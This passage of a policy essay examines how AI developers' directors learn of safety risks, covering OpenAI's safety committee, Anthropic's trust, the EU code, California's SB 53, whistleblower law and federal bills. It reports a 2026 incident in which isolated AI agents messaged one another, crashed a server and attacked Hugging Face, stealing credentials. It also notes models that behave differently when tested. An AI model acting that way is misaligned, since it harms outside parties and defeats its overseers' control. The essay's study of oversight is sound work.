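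Another term, which could be more useful, says the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee had a few engineers working for it, it could use this term to examine test results before any executive summarized them.

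There is no public sign that it has such engineers. Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, found that the nonprofit had hired people to make grants but apparently nobody to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. Kolter was the only director who served on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to designate a second such director and had not done so by September.

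The committee's power over releases may bring it more information than any of its information rights. In the example of the tank, a chief executive gained by keeping quiet because uninformed directors did nothing, but she would lose by it if nothing could go ahead without their approval. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. These delays show that the committee has used its power, but outsiders cannot tell whether they made any model safer without knowing what the committee asked for.

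A veto over releases gives the committee less leverage over models still in training or testing, and OpenAI's hacking incident in 2026 began with such models. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating through an improvised message board on May 12. A team noticed but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

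The public does not know whether anybody told Kolter's committee about the warnings before the attack. Even if somebody had, the first warning would have been of limited use, because the people reporting it did not understand it. The crash on July 4 was harder to misread, but a right to attend board meetings would hardly have helped in the three days before testing resumed. The committee would have needed a rule requiring staff to notify its chair at once when a model gained access it should not have, and to stop testing until he replied.

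The attorneys general also provide some oversight. Senior managers must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give it timely information. But the attorney general did not promise to verify what OpenAI reports. The agreement relies on documents and statements that OpenAI supplied, so the state also depends on the company's candor.

### Anthropic's trust and the European code

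Anthropic addresses the problem partly through how its directors are chosen. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. This should make the directors more willing to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not by itself give them information about the company. If Adams and Ferreira are right, directors this independent especially need sources other than the chief executive.

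The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, let staff anonymously report violations to an executive called the responsible scaling officer. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to a director. For other complaints, the board still depended on the officer to decide which cases were substantial.

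The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assign oversight of serious risks to their supervisory board or another suitable independent body, and to give that body assurance about whether the company's safety measures are adequate. It also asks for enough staff, money and access to information to do the work. The code comes closer to a duty to inform directors than Delaware's case law does, because it concerns the quality of what they learn. However, signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to.

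### California's quarterly reports to directors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the clearest legal duty to tell an AI developer's directors bad news. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size. They must let safety staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously inside the company, and must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in that report.

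The last provision matters most for candor. An employee who believes the chief executive is misleading the board can report it, and the other directors must receive the accusation. The law also calls for sharing the disclosures themselves, so sending directors only a count of complaints would probably violate it.

The duty protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who came across the agents' message board by chance might not qualify. There must also be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who knows only that somebody skipped a safety review may not be able to show a danger that large, though he may still report it if he has reason to believe that the company has broken the law's other rules.

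A quarter is also a long time in AI development. If an employee had filed a report on May 12, when the agents began exchanging messages, OpenAI could lawfully have waited until August, after the attack, to share it with its directors. A company that discovers an actual critical incident must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law sets no comparable deadline for telling the board, so the state could learn of an incident before the directors.

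According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports at frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Boards may not learn much from laws that require companies to do what they already do.

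### When the board is misled or unwilling

Giving directors better information does not help if they refuse to act on it, and some directors will be deceived despite every precaution. In either case, someone outside the company has to learn of the danger, most often from an employee.

Employees have had good reason to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and others were not illegal.

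In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in such a dispute can prove retaliation, and that coworkers who see it happen may stay silent.

California's law deals with both problems for the people it covers. They may report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority even if the company has broken no law. In court, an employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. An employer that had another reason can still win, but it needs good records.

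Late amendments to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints that the amendments weakened the safeguards. Excluding contractors matters because AI developers use outside testers, who may discover a danger before any employee does. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposed federal act of that name meets most of the standards for a strong law but could also exclude contracted evaluators, along with employees who report violations of state AI laws.

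Penalties for false statements are another safeguard. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The exception protects executives who were sincerely too optimistic but had grounds for their optimism. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to the penalty. The company pays, and the ban applies to the company's own statements, so it is doubtful that a chief executive who lied privately to her directors would violate it.

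The law also penalizes large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026 to comply with the California and European rules. Not For Private Gain argues that it is weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators. Under the new framework, the company only "may solicit and obtain input." A regulator can keep developers from weakening their promises by setting the minimum commitments itself.

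In December 2026, Congress was considering several ways to create outside checks on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards; testing before internal use as well as release |
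| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before any advanced model is released |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do most to reduce the public's dependence on executives' candor. Evaluators inside a company could see test results for themselves, much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. They would also test models before the company used them internally, when outsiders know least and a board's veto over releases does not yet apply. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise."

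Government evaluators could still miss a danger, as INPO's did. They would need enough expertise to question some of the best-paid engineers in the world. A model that behaves differently when tested could also mislead them as easily as it misleads the company. Staff might become more guarded around them, for the same reason a chief executive does around a strict board.

Private evaluators may be less independent when the companies they assess pay them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a proposal under which developers could pay their own evaluators, so long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing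 the assessment, so the chief executive would not decide whether to disclose it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

There may also be too few qualified evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is not yet an independent private market for checking AI developers, so the government should do the checking at first. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has nonetheless given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Directors could make better use of these auditors by choosing them and receiving their reports directly, instead of leaving both to the chief executive.

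Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The secretary would need to learn of a danger in time to use that power, and until the evaluators were in place, only the company or its staff could provide that information.
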